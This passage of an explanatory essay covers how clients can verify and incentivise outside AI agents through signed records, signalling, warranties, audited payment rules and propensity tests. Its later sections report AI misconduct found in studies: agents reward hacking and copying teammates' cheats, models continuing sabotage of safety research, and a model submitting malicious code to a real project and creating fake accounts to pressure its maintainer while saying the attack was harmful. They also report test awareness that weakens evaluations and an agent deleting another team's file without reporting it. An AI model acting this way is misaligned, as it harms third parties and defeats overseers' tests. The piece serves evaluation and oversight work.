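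Liu and Yu measured the delay in a small workflow where one agent found a second agent's A2A card and sent it a task, and the second agent called an MCP tool and wrote a reply. Over 30 tasks, the average time was 813.1 milliseconds with doubly signed records, 5.5% more than the 770.8 without any. A simpler design with one signature does less work but averaged 826.2, so much of the variation was probably noise. The direct measurements of each step are more informative. Creating the record took 11.6 milliseconds and checking it took 16.7, compared with 681.3 for the model to write its reply. All the programs ran on one computer, so real networks would add to the delay.

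The records are only as reliable as the hosting software, which could sign something other than what it released. Two colluding companies could also sign for a delegation that never happened. And a signature doesn't identify the model that wrote the summary.

Zhou proves that one agent whose work nobody can verify breaks the end-to-end check for every agent after it. If the clause extractor is such an agent, the planner may be able to prove that the right summariser ran, but not that it received the right clauses.

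The records are more useful for assigning responsibility. A provider that secretly forwards a contract to another system must still sign the summary that comes back, so the client can hold the provider responsible without knowing which system did the work.

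## Making false claims unprofitable

A signed record can show which provider delivered a bad summary, but it deters nobody unless the provider then loses something. A client that can't test every provider can try to arrange payments and penalties so that a false claim costs more than it earns. Economists developed the main ideas between 1970 and 1982, in papers on used cars, job applicants and strategic communication. Most of the theory applies to AI agents, but it assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell.

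### Why free claims carry no information

Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send and binds nobody. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver and sends a message before the receiver makes a decision that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone, the sender reveals only a rough range that contains the truth. Such messages can be informative when the two sides want sufficiently similar things. But a provider that earns money from every job wants the client to choose it whether or not it is good, so the client can learn nothing about its quality from its listing.

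*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows that hidden quality can stop trade. Buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one will pay only for the average. Owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers the average further. In Akerlof's numerical example, cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and each car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at 1 or less will sell. Those cars are worth an average of 0.5 to their owners and 0.75 to buyers, so nobody buys. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though every sale would have benefited both sides. Akerlof counts this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose.

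A costly signal costs less to send truthfully than falsely. In an example from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), less productive workers produce 1 and more productive workers produce 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everybody else. Getting 1.5 units leaves a more productive worker with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without studying, but leaves a less productive worker with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units sorts the workers perfectly, although education doesn't improve anyone's work in this example. Requiring 1.9 units instead of 1.1 costs the productive workers more without improving the sorting.

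### When a credential separates good providers from poor ones

Mittal applies this reasoning to agents. In the numerical version, good providers are right 92% of the time and poor ones 55%. For simplicity, a provider's earnings per job equal the reliability that clients attribute to it. A poor provider that passes as good therefore gains g = 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37 per job.

If false claims carry no penalty, clients can't tell good providers from poor ones by how they describe themselves. Suppose clients trusted summarisers that called themselves "expert" more than those that called themselves "competent". Every "competent" summariser would switch to "expert". Clients would then value every provider at the average, which is 0.735 if half of them are good. A good provider that could earn 0.80 elsewhere would leave, and only the poor ones would remain. They would have no reason to pay for better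 quality, since clients wouldn't notice it.

Now suppose providers can obtain a credential that costs a good provider c_H and a poor one c_H + c. It separates them if two conditions hold:

- c_H ≤ g, so that a good provider finds the credential worth having.
- c > g − c_H, so that a poor provider doesn't.

If c_H is 0.05, the extra cost to a poor provider must exceed 0.32 to deter it from buying the credential. At an extra cost of 0.40, a poor provider with the credential would keep 0.92 − 0.45 = 0.47, which is less than the 0.55 it would earn by being honest. At an extra cost of 0.20, it would keep 0.67, so it would buy the credential. When only good providers buy the credential, each keeps 0.87, and a poor provider has a reason to spend up to 0.32 per job on becoming good.

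A paid test can create the difference in cost. Suppose providers pay for each attempt at a five-task test and can retake it until they pass. If the pass mark is five out of five, a good provider needs about 1.5 attempts on average and a poor one about 20. A fee that costs the good provider 0.05 in total would cost the poor one about 0.65, so the difference, c, is 0.60 and the credential works. If the pass mark is four out of five, the poor provider needs only about four attempts and c is 0.13, which is too small for the credential to work. The lenient mark was better for a planner testing each provider once, but it makes a weak credential when providers can retake the test.

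The fee also has to grow with the amount of work the credential brings in. If the credential covers 100 jobs, passing as good is worth 37, and a poor provider would spend 0.65 to get it. With the strict pass mark, the test would deter a poor provider only if it cost a good one more than about 2.8 in total.

Mittal argues that we should expect separation, because a good provider that clients treat as average can always profit by obtaining the credential. But this isn't true when nearly all providers are good. If 90% are, a provider without the credential earns the average of 0.883, while a good provider that bought it would keep only 0.87, so none would buy it. Such a market probably wouldn't last, because no provider gains by paying for quality. Once the share of good providers fell below about 86%, the credential would be worth buying again.

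Mittal's simulation shows the same pattern over time. When claims are free, the reliability clients get falls to about 0.55 within a few rounds. When false claims cost 1.5 times what the claimant gains from them, it stays near 0.92. The simulation illustrates the model but doesn't measure a real market, because it contains no language models, and Mittal chose both reliabilities and assumed that somebody can check every result.

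### What reputation adds

A client that remembers bad work can make lying more expensive. Let δ be the present value of one unit of payment received one job later, which is below 1 partly because the provider may not stay in business. Losing the premium g on every later job costs the provider g × δ/(1 − δ) in present value. If the chance of detection is p, Mittal puts the expected cost of a false claim at about p × g × δ/(1 − δ).

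If δ = 0.95, then δ/(1 − δ) = 19. A poor summariser gets 45% of contracts wrong. If a lawyer checks one summary in five, the chance of detection on each job is 0.09, and the expected loss is 0.09 × 0.37 × 19 = 0.63. That exceeds the 0.37 gained by overclaiming, so reputation is enough to deter it without any credential. If the lawyer checks only one summary in 50, the expected loss falls to 0.06 and overclaiming is profitable.

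The formula applies to a provider that can do good work but is tempted to cut corners, for instance by running a cheaper model for one job. It overstates how much a provider that can't do good work stands to lose. Once clients find out, that provider earns 0.55, the same as if it had been honest from the start, and it keeps the extra money it made before then. Reputation can deter it only if exposure costs it more than the premium. If clients stopped hiring it altogether, overclaiming would be worth about 6.8 over its career at the higher rate of checking and about 15.7 at the lower rate, compared with 11 for honesty.

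Clients can't reasonably drop a provider after one mistake, because even a good summariser gets 8% of contracts wrong. They need to check enough jobs to tell a good summariser's error rate from a worse one's.

### New names and bought praise

These measures work only if the provider keeps its name. If clients trust a new name as much as an old one with a clean record, a provider that is caught loses only the price of registering again. Clients can protect themselves by paying newcomers less until they have a record, but honest newcomers then earn less because of the dishonest ones, and established providers gain an advantage they may not deserve. Mittal accepts that a protocol may be unable to solve the lemons problem where identities are disposable.

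A provider can also fake a good reputation for its agent. On the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied, this took a single feedback record, which cost between $0.0027 and $0.055. The registry's own summary of ratings is a plain average, so one extreme rating or many from the same account can move it. One reviewer left 1,181 records about a single agent. According to *AgentValve* (2026), one top rating can lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90 on each of the three blockchains.

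Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's influence and accepting feedback only with evidence of a real interaction. This would make fake praise more expensive, but perhaps not by much. Someone who owns both the reviewer and the provider can pay themselves for a sham job and lose only the platform and blockchain fees. The limit on each reviewer also does little if one person can open a thousand accounts.

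*Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates a marketplace and includes an attack in which one deceptive operator runs several sellers, each with a separate reputation. Buyers can't tell from the names which sellers share an operator. A seller's reputation is the share of positive votes among its last ten, so ten positive votes in a row would cancel the effect of any number of earlier negative ones.

AgentValve limits the damage that fake identities can do instead of trying to identify them. Each honest agent extends only a limited amount of trust to others, and a group of fake identities can't increase the total trust it receives from honest agents by adding members or having them vouch for each other. A cap like this limits how much money buyers can lose, but they still have to find out which providers are good.

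### Warranties and bonds

A warranty costs a poor provider more than a good one, because a poor provider has more errors to pay for. Akerlof names guarantees as one of the obvious remedies for uncertain quality, since they move the risk from the buyer to the seller. Suppose the summariser's provider charges the good provider's price of 0.92 and refunds it in full whenever a summary is wrong. A good provider keeps 0.85 per summary on average. A poor provider posing as good keeps 0.51, less than the 0.55 it could earn honestly.

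This calculation assumes that clients notice every error. If they notice only half, the poor provider keeps 0.71 and the refund no longer deters it. To deter it, the warranty would have to pay about 1.8 times the price for each error found. Indemnification clauses are a hard case because an error may surface only years later, when somebody makes a claim under the contract.

A provider could promise a refund and then disappear, so the client may want a bond, which is money that a third party holds and pays out if the work is bad. The bond has to be large enough to cover all the jobs it backs at once. If a provider posts a bond of 20 and takes 1,000 jobs at once, it risks only 0.02 per job and can profitably do all of them badly. Someone also has to rule on disputes, since a client could try to collect the money by claiming that a correct summary is wrong.

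*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) analyses a market in which sellers can stake money on a claim of high quality and buyers can challenge it. If buyers respond rationally, there is an equilibrium in which sellers describe everything truthfully and buyers reject any claim of high quality that has no stake behind it. Claims of low quality need no stake, because sellers gain nothing by understating quality. Without stakes, the market collapses into one that sells only low-quality goods. In the paper's example, sellers earn 9 per round in that market, compared with 16 when they are honest and stake money. But most of that advantage disappears if the stake has to come from the same budget as production. Requiring stakes can therefore exclude a good provider that is short of cash.

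Paying only for successful work can attract the wrong provider, so it is not equivalent to a warranty. Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, show that when the client pays only on success, an agent's incentives depend only on its cost divided by its probability of success, which is the lowest success payment that makes the work worth doing. Suppose a careful summariser spends 0.30 per contract and is right 92% of the time, while a careless one spends 0.10 and is right 55% of the time. The careful one needs at least 0.33 per success and the careless one only 0.18, so the careless one can underbid it.

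Bollini and colleagues' best mechanism for a single task selects an agent based on both its bid and how likely its type is to succeed. The client must know how common each type is. In their model, the client loses only the missing result when an agent fails. Relying on a wrong summary does further harm, so the contract also needs a penalty for errors.

### When stated confidence decides who gets the job

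If a planner asks several agents how likely they are to be right and chooses the most confident, the agents have a reason to exaggerate. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 200 web-search questions. Six agents built on Qwen and DeepSeek models competed for two places on each question. The researchers fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the same model for a final confidence under different payment rules.

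| What the agent was told | Average rise in stated confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about payment | 0 (the baseline) | 0% |
| Being selected brings a benefit | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same, plus a score for accuracy | 0.070 | 51.6% |

The eligible agents were those whose initial confidence was too low for them to be selected. When only selection was rewarded, nearly all of them raised their confidence enough to cross the cutoff. With an ordinary accuracy score, they exaggerated less, but about half still crossed it.

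The accuracy score in the last row was the Brier score, 1 − (r − y)², where r is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On its own, this score rewards honesty, because an agent that overstates its belief by d loses d² on average. But when d is small, d² is tiny, while an agent that wins selection gets the full benefit however small its overstatement. Suppose an agent believes it has a 60% chance of being right and its rival has reported 65%. If it says 66%, it loses an average of 0.0036 on the score and wins the place. If the place is worth 0.10, the agent gains by lying. Multiplying the score by ten raises the loss to 0.036, which still isn't enough to deter it. Giving the score more weight reduces how far an agent will exaggerate, but an agent whose belief is close enough to the cutoff will still gain by lying.

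Zhou and colleagues' solution is an audited payment rule with four parts:

1. The platform deducts the benefit of being selected, so winning a place brings no profit in itself.
2. It charges a selected agent for the value that the other agents lose because of its presence, judged by their own reports.
3. It audits answers at random, including those it didn't select, and pays a selected agent if the audit finds its answer right.
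4. It pays every audited agent an accuracy score.

If the platform audits one answer in ten, it multiplies the audit payments by ten to keep the average the same.

In the example, suppose one place is available and a correct answer in that place is worth 1. The agent that believes it has a 60% chance of being right but reports 66% expects to receive 0.60 for its answer and pays 0.65 for displacing its rival. It loses 0.05 on the exchange and another 0.0036 on the score. If it believed 70%, it would report that, win the place and gain 0.05. Telling the truth earns an agent more on average than any other report, whatever the other agents report.

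A simpler rule that only cancels the selection benefit and gives the agent the accuracy score also makes truth the best reply. But the lie in the example then lowers the agent's payoff by just 0.0036, so an agent that calculates its payoffs roughly might tell it anyway. For lies large enough to change who was selected, the audited rule nearly doubled the average loss, from 0.335 to 0.646.

Language models can follow these rules, at least with help. Zhou and colleagues gave the agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report but left the choice to them. With the tool, 0.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff under the audited rule and 2.1% under the simpler one. Under the ordinary accuracy score, 75.3% did, so seeing the payoffs didn't make agents honest when lying raised their expected payoff. The simpler rule reproduced the truthful selection on 92.5% of questions,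 compared with 85.5% for the audited rule.

The proof that telling the truth is the best reply assumes that agents care only about their average payoff in the current round, that they finish their answers before reporting their confidence, and that the platform knows exactly what selection is worth to them. The platform usually won't know this, because a provider may want a job for the client's data, for publicity or as a route to later work. Any benefit that the platform fails to deduct makes lying near the cutoff profitable again. When the researchers misjudged the benefit by 5% in a controlled test, the audited rule still made the truthful selection 46.5% of the time, compared with about 15% for the simpler rule.

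Auditing one answer in ten also makes payments erratic. Compared with full auditing, their variance was 15 times higher on the web questions and 30 times higher on a database task. A small provider might not tolerate that, even if the average payment is fair. The proof doesn't cover collusion between agents, and the platform may have to pay out more than it collects.

### Markets run by language models

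Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 agents act as experts and clients in a market where only the experts know what a client needs. Four experts competed for four clients, each equally likely to have a big or a small problem. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the client, and staying out of the market was worth 1.6.

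Economic theory predicts that unconstrained experts will always give the cheap treatment and bill for the expensive one. Competition should push the price down to 3, and clients should still come because they gain 2 on average at that price. When the market ran for one round, experts without special instructions always planned to cheat, as predicted. But they set an average price of about 8 for the expensive treatment, and no client came.

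In a second version, experts had to charge for the treatment they gave. A client could then judge an expert's incentives by comparing the profit on each treatment. Experts told to maximise their own payoff charged 5 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the expensive one, which earned them 3 either way and gave them no reason to cheat. No clients chose them. Experts with no stated goal charged 4 and 7, so they earned more from the cheap treatment, and every client went to them. The clients apparently chose on price and ignored the experts' incentives.

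Only liability, a rule that forced experts to solve the client's problem, reliably got clients to take part regardless of the experts' goals. Under this rule, every client took part. Experts still overcharged, which moved money from clients to experts but left no problems unsolved.

Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most clients joined the market, but the cheating continued. Letting clients recognise individual experts raised or lowered clients' income, depending on the experts' instructions. When experts had no stated goal, they gave the cheap treatment to 87% of clients with big problems, down from nearly 100%, and clients' income rose from 103 to 184. When experts were self-interested, clients' income fell from 160 to 55, below the 102 they could have had by staying out of the market. Low prices kept them returning to experts who cheated them.

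The experts cheated as theory predicts, but they set the wrong prices, and clients didn't interpret incentives as they should in theory. The weak effect of reputation is consistent with theory. All the agents knew the game would end after 16 rounds, so an expert had no reason to be honest in the last round, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Each client also saw only its own history. Reputation might work better with a public record in a market with no fixed end.

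In an experiment published in 2011, people who played the same game benefited more consistently from the rules. Their market achieved 13% of the possible gains, and making the treatment verifiable raised that to 34%. For GPT-5.1 agents with no stated goal, verifiability lowered the share from 47% to 9%. Telling the experts to maximise the combined payoff nearly eliminated the cheating, but a planner doesn't write the instructions of the agents it hires.

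These results come from one model, and newer ones may reason better about incentives. Other evidence also suggests that language models don't treat non-binding messages as theory predicts. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let four small open models exchange such messages before each round of simple two-player games. The messages reduced how often agents switched their choice between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%, and raised their average payoffs. The messages helped in these games, but a planner that responds this strongly to them could also respond to a dishonest provider's.

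A client should therefore calculate the incentives in ordinary code instead of leaving the planner's model to infer them from a price list. For example, the client can reject any provider that doesn't offer a warranty of a certain size.

### Providers that do not know their own quality

Signalling works because a poor provider knows it is poor and decides that pretending isn't worth it. Mittal's proof assumes that every provider observes its own type, as do Bollini and colleagues. Yet Mittal also describes overclaiming by agents as "a faithful report of a wrong self-belief". The assumption fails for any provider that fits this description, and the experiments on models' predictions of their own success suggest that honest overconfidence is common.

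A summariser might be right 55% of the time but believe it is right 92% of the time. It would then expect to keep 0.85 per job after refunds, so it would offer the warranty as readily as a good provider would, but it would actually keep 0.51. Refunds would partly compensate the client, but the client could no longer use the warranty to choose a provider. The provider might eventually learn its true accuracy from its losses, though some models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment kept accepting work that earned them almost nothing.

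A test still works in this case, because an overconfident summariser fails it as often as a well-calibrated one. It might pay for more attempts than it should, but it has only a 5% chance of getting five out of five on each attempt. When a provider's self-assessment is poor, the client should therefore give more weight to credentials based on measured results than to those based on the provider's willingness to take a risk.

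Penalties can also give the provider a reason to find out how good its system is. The model may not know its own success rate, but the company that runs it can measure that rate. Suppose the company thinks there is an even chance that its summariser is good. If claims are free, it gains nothing by checking. With the full-refund warranty, it expects to keep 0.676 per job if it offers the warranty without testing, and 0.698 if it tests the summariser first and offers the warranty only if the result is good. Over 1,000 jobs, a perfectly accurate test would therefore be worth 22. This works only if the penalty falls on the company, since an AI model with a simulated budget can't commission an evaluation of itself.

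The audited payment rule has the same limit. It makes an agent report what it believes, so an agent that believes it has a 90% chance of being right will say 90% even if it is right only 55% of the time. The client can correct for this using past results, as in *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026), a system that auctions the steps of a problem to different models. Agora adjusts each model's stated confidence according to how often similar statements proved right, subtracts a penalty for cost and gives the step to the highest bidder. When it can check answers, it keeps updating the adjustment.

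On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Agora scored 71.9%, compared with 68.1% for the stronger of its two models alone. On scientific programming, it scored 44.4%, barely ahead of the stronger model's 44.2% and behind the 45.4% of a simpler method that called the stronger model only when the weaker one's answers disagreed. The developers think Agora gained so little there because they had calibrated it on competitive programming, a different kind of work. A record of confidence on supply contracts might be similarly unhelpful for employment contracts.

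Agora's models also gained nothing by winning. A commercial provider that knew the client would mark down its confidence could state a higher number, or start again under a new name without its record. The client needs the payment rule to discourage deliberate exaggeration and the correction to deal with honest mistakes. Both require someone to check a random sample of the finished work.

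## Checking what a system intends

Payment rules can deter only misconduct that somebody discovers. If the summariser delivers a correct summary but also passes the contract to a competitor, the client has no reason to withhold payment. So the client also needs to know what the system tends to do when it has a choice, which is harder to check than what it can do.

Good conduct is much easier to fake on a test than ability. A weak summariser can't produce correct summaries on demand, but a summariser that leaks contracts only has to recognise the test and not leak during it.

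Tests can also miss rare misconduct, just as they miss rare mistakes. By the formula for straight passes, it would take about 30,000 clean tests to show that the leak rate is below one in 10,000, and each test would have to give the system a real opportunity to leak. Even then, the result would cover only situations like those in the tests, but the client is relying on every choice the system will make.

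### What "intent" can mean

The client can check an AI system's propensity, meaning how often it breaks a rule in a given kind of situation. It can also compare the plan the system states with what the system does next. Neither check requires the client to settle whether the system has intentions in the way people do.

Propensity depends heavily on the situation, including how other agents behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with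 2% of the others. A planner that has tested the summariser alone therefore can't assume the summariser will behave as well in a chain of agents.

The operator's goals are separate from the model's. A company can run a trustworthy model and still keep a copy of every contract it receives, and no test of the model would reveal this. Evidence about the operator has to come from its legal obligations, its past conduct and what it stands to gain.

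### Tests with a chance to cheat

A propensity test gives the system an ordinary job, a rule and an opportunity to break the rule. For example, a firm that runs the summariser in its own sandbox could give it a contract with the liability schedule missing, and put a schedule with an invented cap of 4,317,000 in a folder that the instructions forbid it to use. The summariser should report that the schedule is missing. If the invented figure appears in the summary, the summariser has used the forbidden folder.

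The invented figure lets ordinary software detect the cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies the same idea to command-line tasks. It plants shortcuts whose use a program can detect, because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. UK AISI used an AI monitor to count cheating in its own tests, and it treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases.

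The security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The table shows some of the results.

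| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

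Even the lowest rate matters to a client with many jobs. If each of 300 jobs offered a similar temptation, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would have a 91% chance of cheating at least once. Most real jobs are probably less tempting than scenarios designed to tempt the agent. The tracker also tests models in Gray Swan's own set-up, and a provider's prompts and tools could make the same model behave better or worse.

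The point at which a test begins can also change the result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models working as research assistants in a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research. In later tests, UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage by any model. But when a test began with sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never.

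### What a system answers when asked

Asking a system how it would behave is easy, but an incident in July 2026 shows that the answer may be of little use. UK AISI had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

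Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools, starting from the point where the model was about to submit the code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. For each version, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns and separately asked it about the attack.

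After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its conduct didn't change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But it gave the same answer about harm as models that did attack, so a client couldn't have used that answer to choose between them.

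This doesn't show that the models were lying. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may affect how a model answers a direct question more than how it acts during a long, difficult task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in other UK AISI tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it anyway.

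A client that asks the summariser whether it will keep a contract confidential therefore learns mainly whether the system can state the rule. The client should reject the summariser if it says it would share the contract, and should still test its behaviour if it promises not to.

### Why a system held back

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the July behaviour was a one-off. The next table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and the main reason in its written reasoning when it didn't.

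| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
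| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score but should not worry an overseer equally. If GPT-5.5 held back mostly because the attack looked impractical, it might attack when given better tools or an easier target. A low rate of misconduct is reassuring only if the system had the ability and opportunity to misbehave.

A system's written reasoning is useful for checking what it intends, but it is better at revealing misconduct than at ruling it out. In the replays, between 11% and 57% of a model's attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people.

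The reasoning can also contain errors that favor what the system is already doing. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% of its answers, it cited the date, 2026, as evidence that its surroundings were artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument across the models, and all of them supported the conclusion that would allow the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning", though they had no access to the training data that could explain it. An overseer should therefore compare the reasoning with the actions and not accept the system's account of why an action was allowed.

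A planner hiring an outside agent usually can't see the agent's reasoning, and is even less likely to see the model's internal activity, which can contain signs of things the model never writes down. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this access because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. However, the blue team in UK AISI's auditing game found that harmless habits can also set off detectors that look for these signs.

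### The record in use

Reviewing a system's past conduct avoids the artificiality of a test, but somebody has to find the bad cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records for cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of records that contained a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million records found the same four and nothing else as serious.

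The 481 million records came largely from tests and training, and the first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million of them, using signs of internet access such as web addresses. In most of the others, the model probably had no chance to do this kind of harm, so it would be misleading to put the risk at four in 481 million.

*Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 public user reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 121 of them severe. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the jobs that went well, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

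*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the evaluation organisation METR, includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. A firm therefore has good reason to keep and read logs of its own agents, though a client of an outside provider would have to rely on the provider to do so.

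### When the system suspects a test

Test awareness, or evaluation awareness, is a system's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. The earlier Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs in the hacking exercises. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months.

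Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the system may suspect it is being tested. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 10% chance that the summariser leaks contracts whenever it doesn't suspect a test, and only then. If the summariser suspects a test in 2% of test runs, one clean run lowers that estimate to about 0.2%. If it suspects a test in 96% of them, one clean run lowers the estimate only to 9.6%, and ten lower it to 6.9%. Reaching 0.2% would take about 100 clean runs, assuming the summariser's suspicions vary independently from run to run. If something in the scenario always gives the test away, more runs won't help.

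A system that considers that it might be in a test may still behave as it normally would. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness from "evaluation invariance", which means behaving the same whether or not the system expects to be tested. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior.

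Awareness of being tested can improve or worsen a model's behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. When agents faced warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, all six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use.

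The follow-up experiment may explain the difference. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated had no significant effect on its results, but telling it the correct purpose of the test improved them substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose made them substantially worse. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of hacking skill might therefore attack, while one that recognises the test's purpose might not. A client can't correct for this by adjusting test scores by a standard amount, because it may not know whether a score is too high or too low.

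Anthropic's newer models had low attack rates, but they were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect they were in an alignment evaluation, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

Bad behaviour is still strong evidence even if the system wrote that everything was simulated, because systems sometimes mistake real work for a simulation too. OpenAI found signs of a model making this mistake in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

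### Making the tests more informative

The most direct response is to make tests more realistic. UK AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings where people actually use agents. However, tests have to become more realistic as models get better at recognizing them. In the simulated hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. Connecting a system to the real world is the most convincing test, but that is how the July incident affected real people.

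An evaluator can instead take the record of a real job, cut it off just before an important decision and let the system continue with simulated tools, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. Everything up to that point is real, so there are fewer signs of a test. The method covers only situations that have already occurred, and the system may still notice something odd about the simulated tools' replies.

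A third approach is to run the same scenario with and without signs of testing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes adding one line to a prompt to state that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The drop is good evidence that Fable 5.2's conduct in that scenario depended on what it believed about the test. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one scenario, and peralice calls it tentative.

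A comparison that shows no difference is harder to interpret, because the system may have recognised the test in both versions. Fable 5.2 cheated very little on most of peralice's purpose-built scenarios, but it exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. The client should therefore also test the system on ordinary work where opportunities to cheat arise naturally.

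The client can test for leaks by including a realistic contract for an invented company among the summariser's normal jobs, with a contact address that appears nowhere else. If a message arrives at that address, somebody has probably used the contract without permission, though the client can't tell whether the model or its operator was responsible. If no message arrives, that is only weak evidence that nothing leaked, because whoever received the contract might never write to the address.

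### Working with a system whose intent is uncertain

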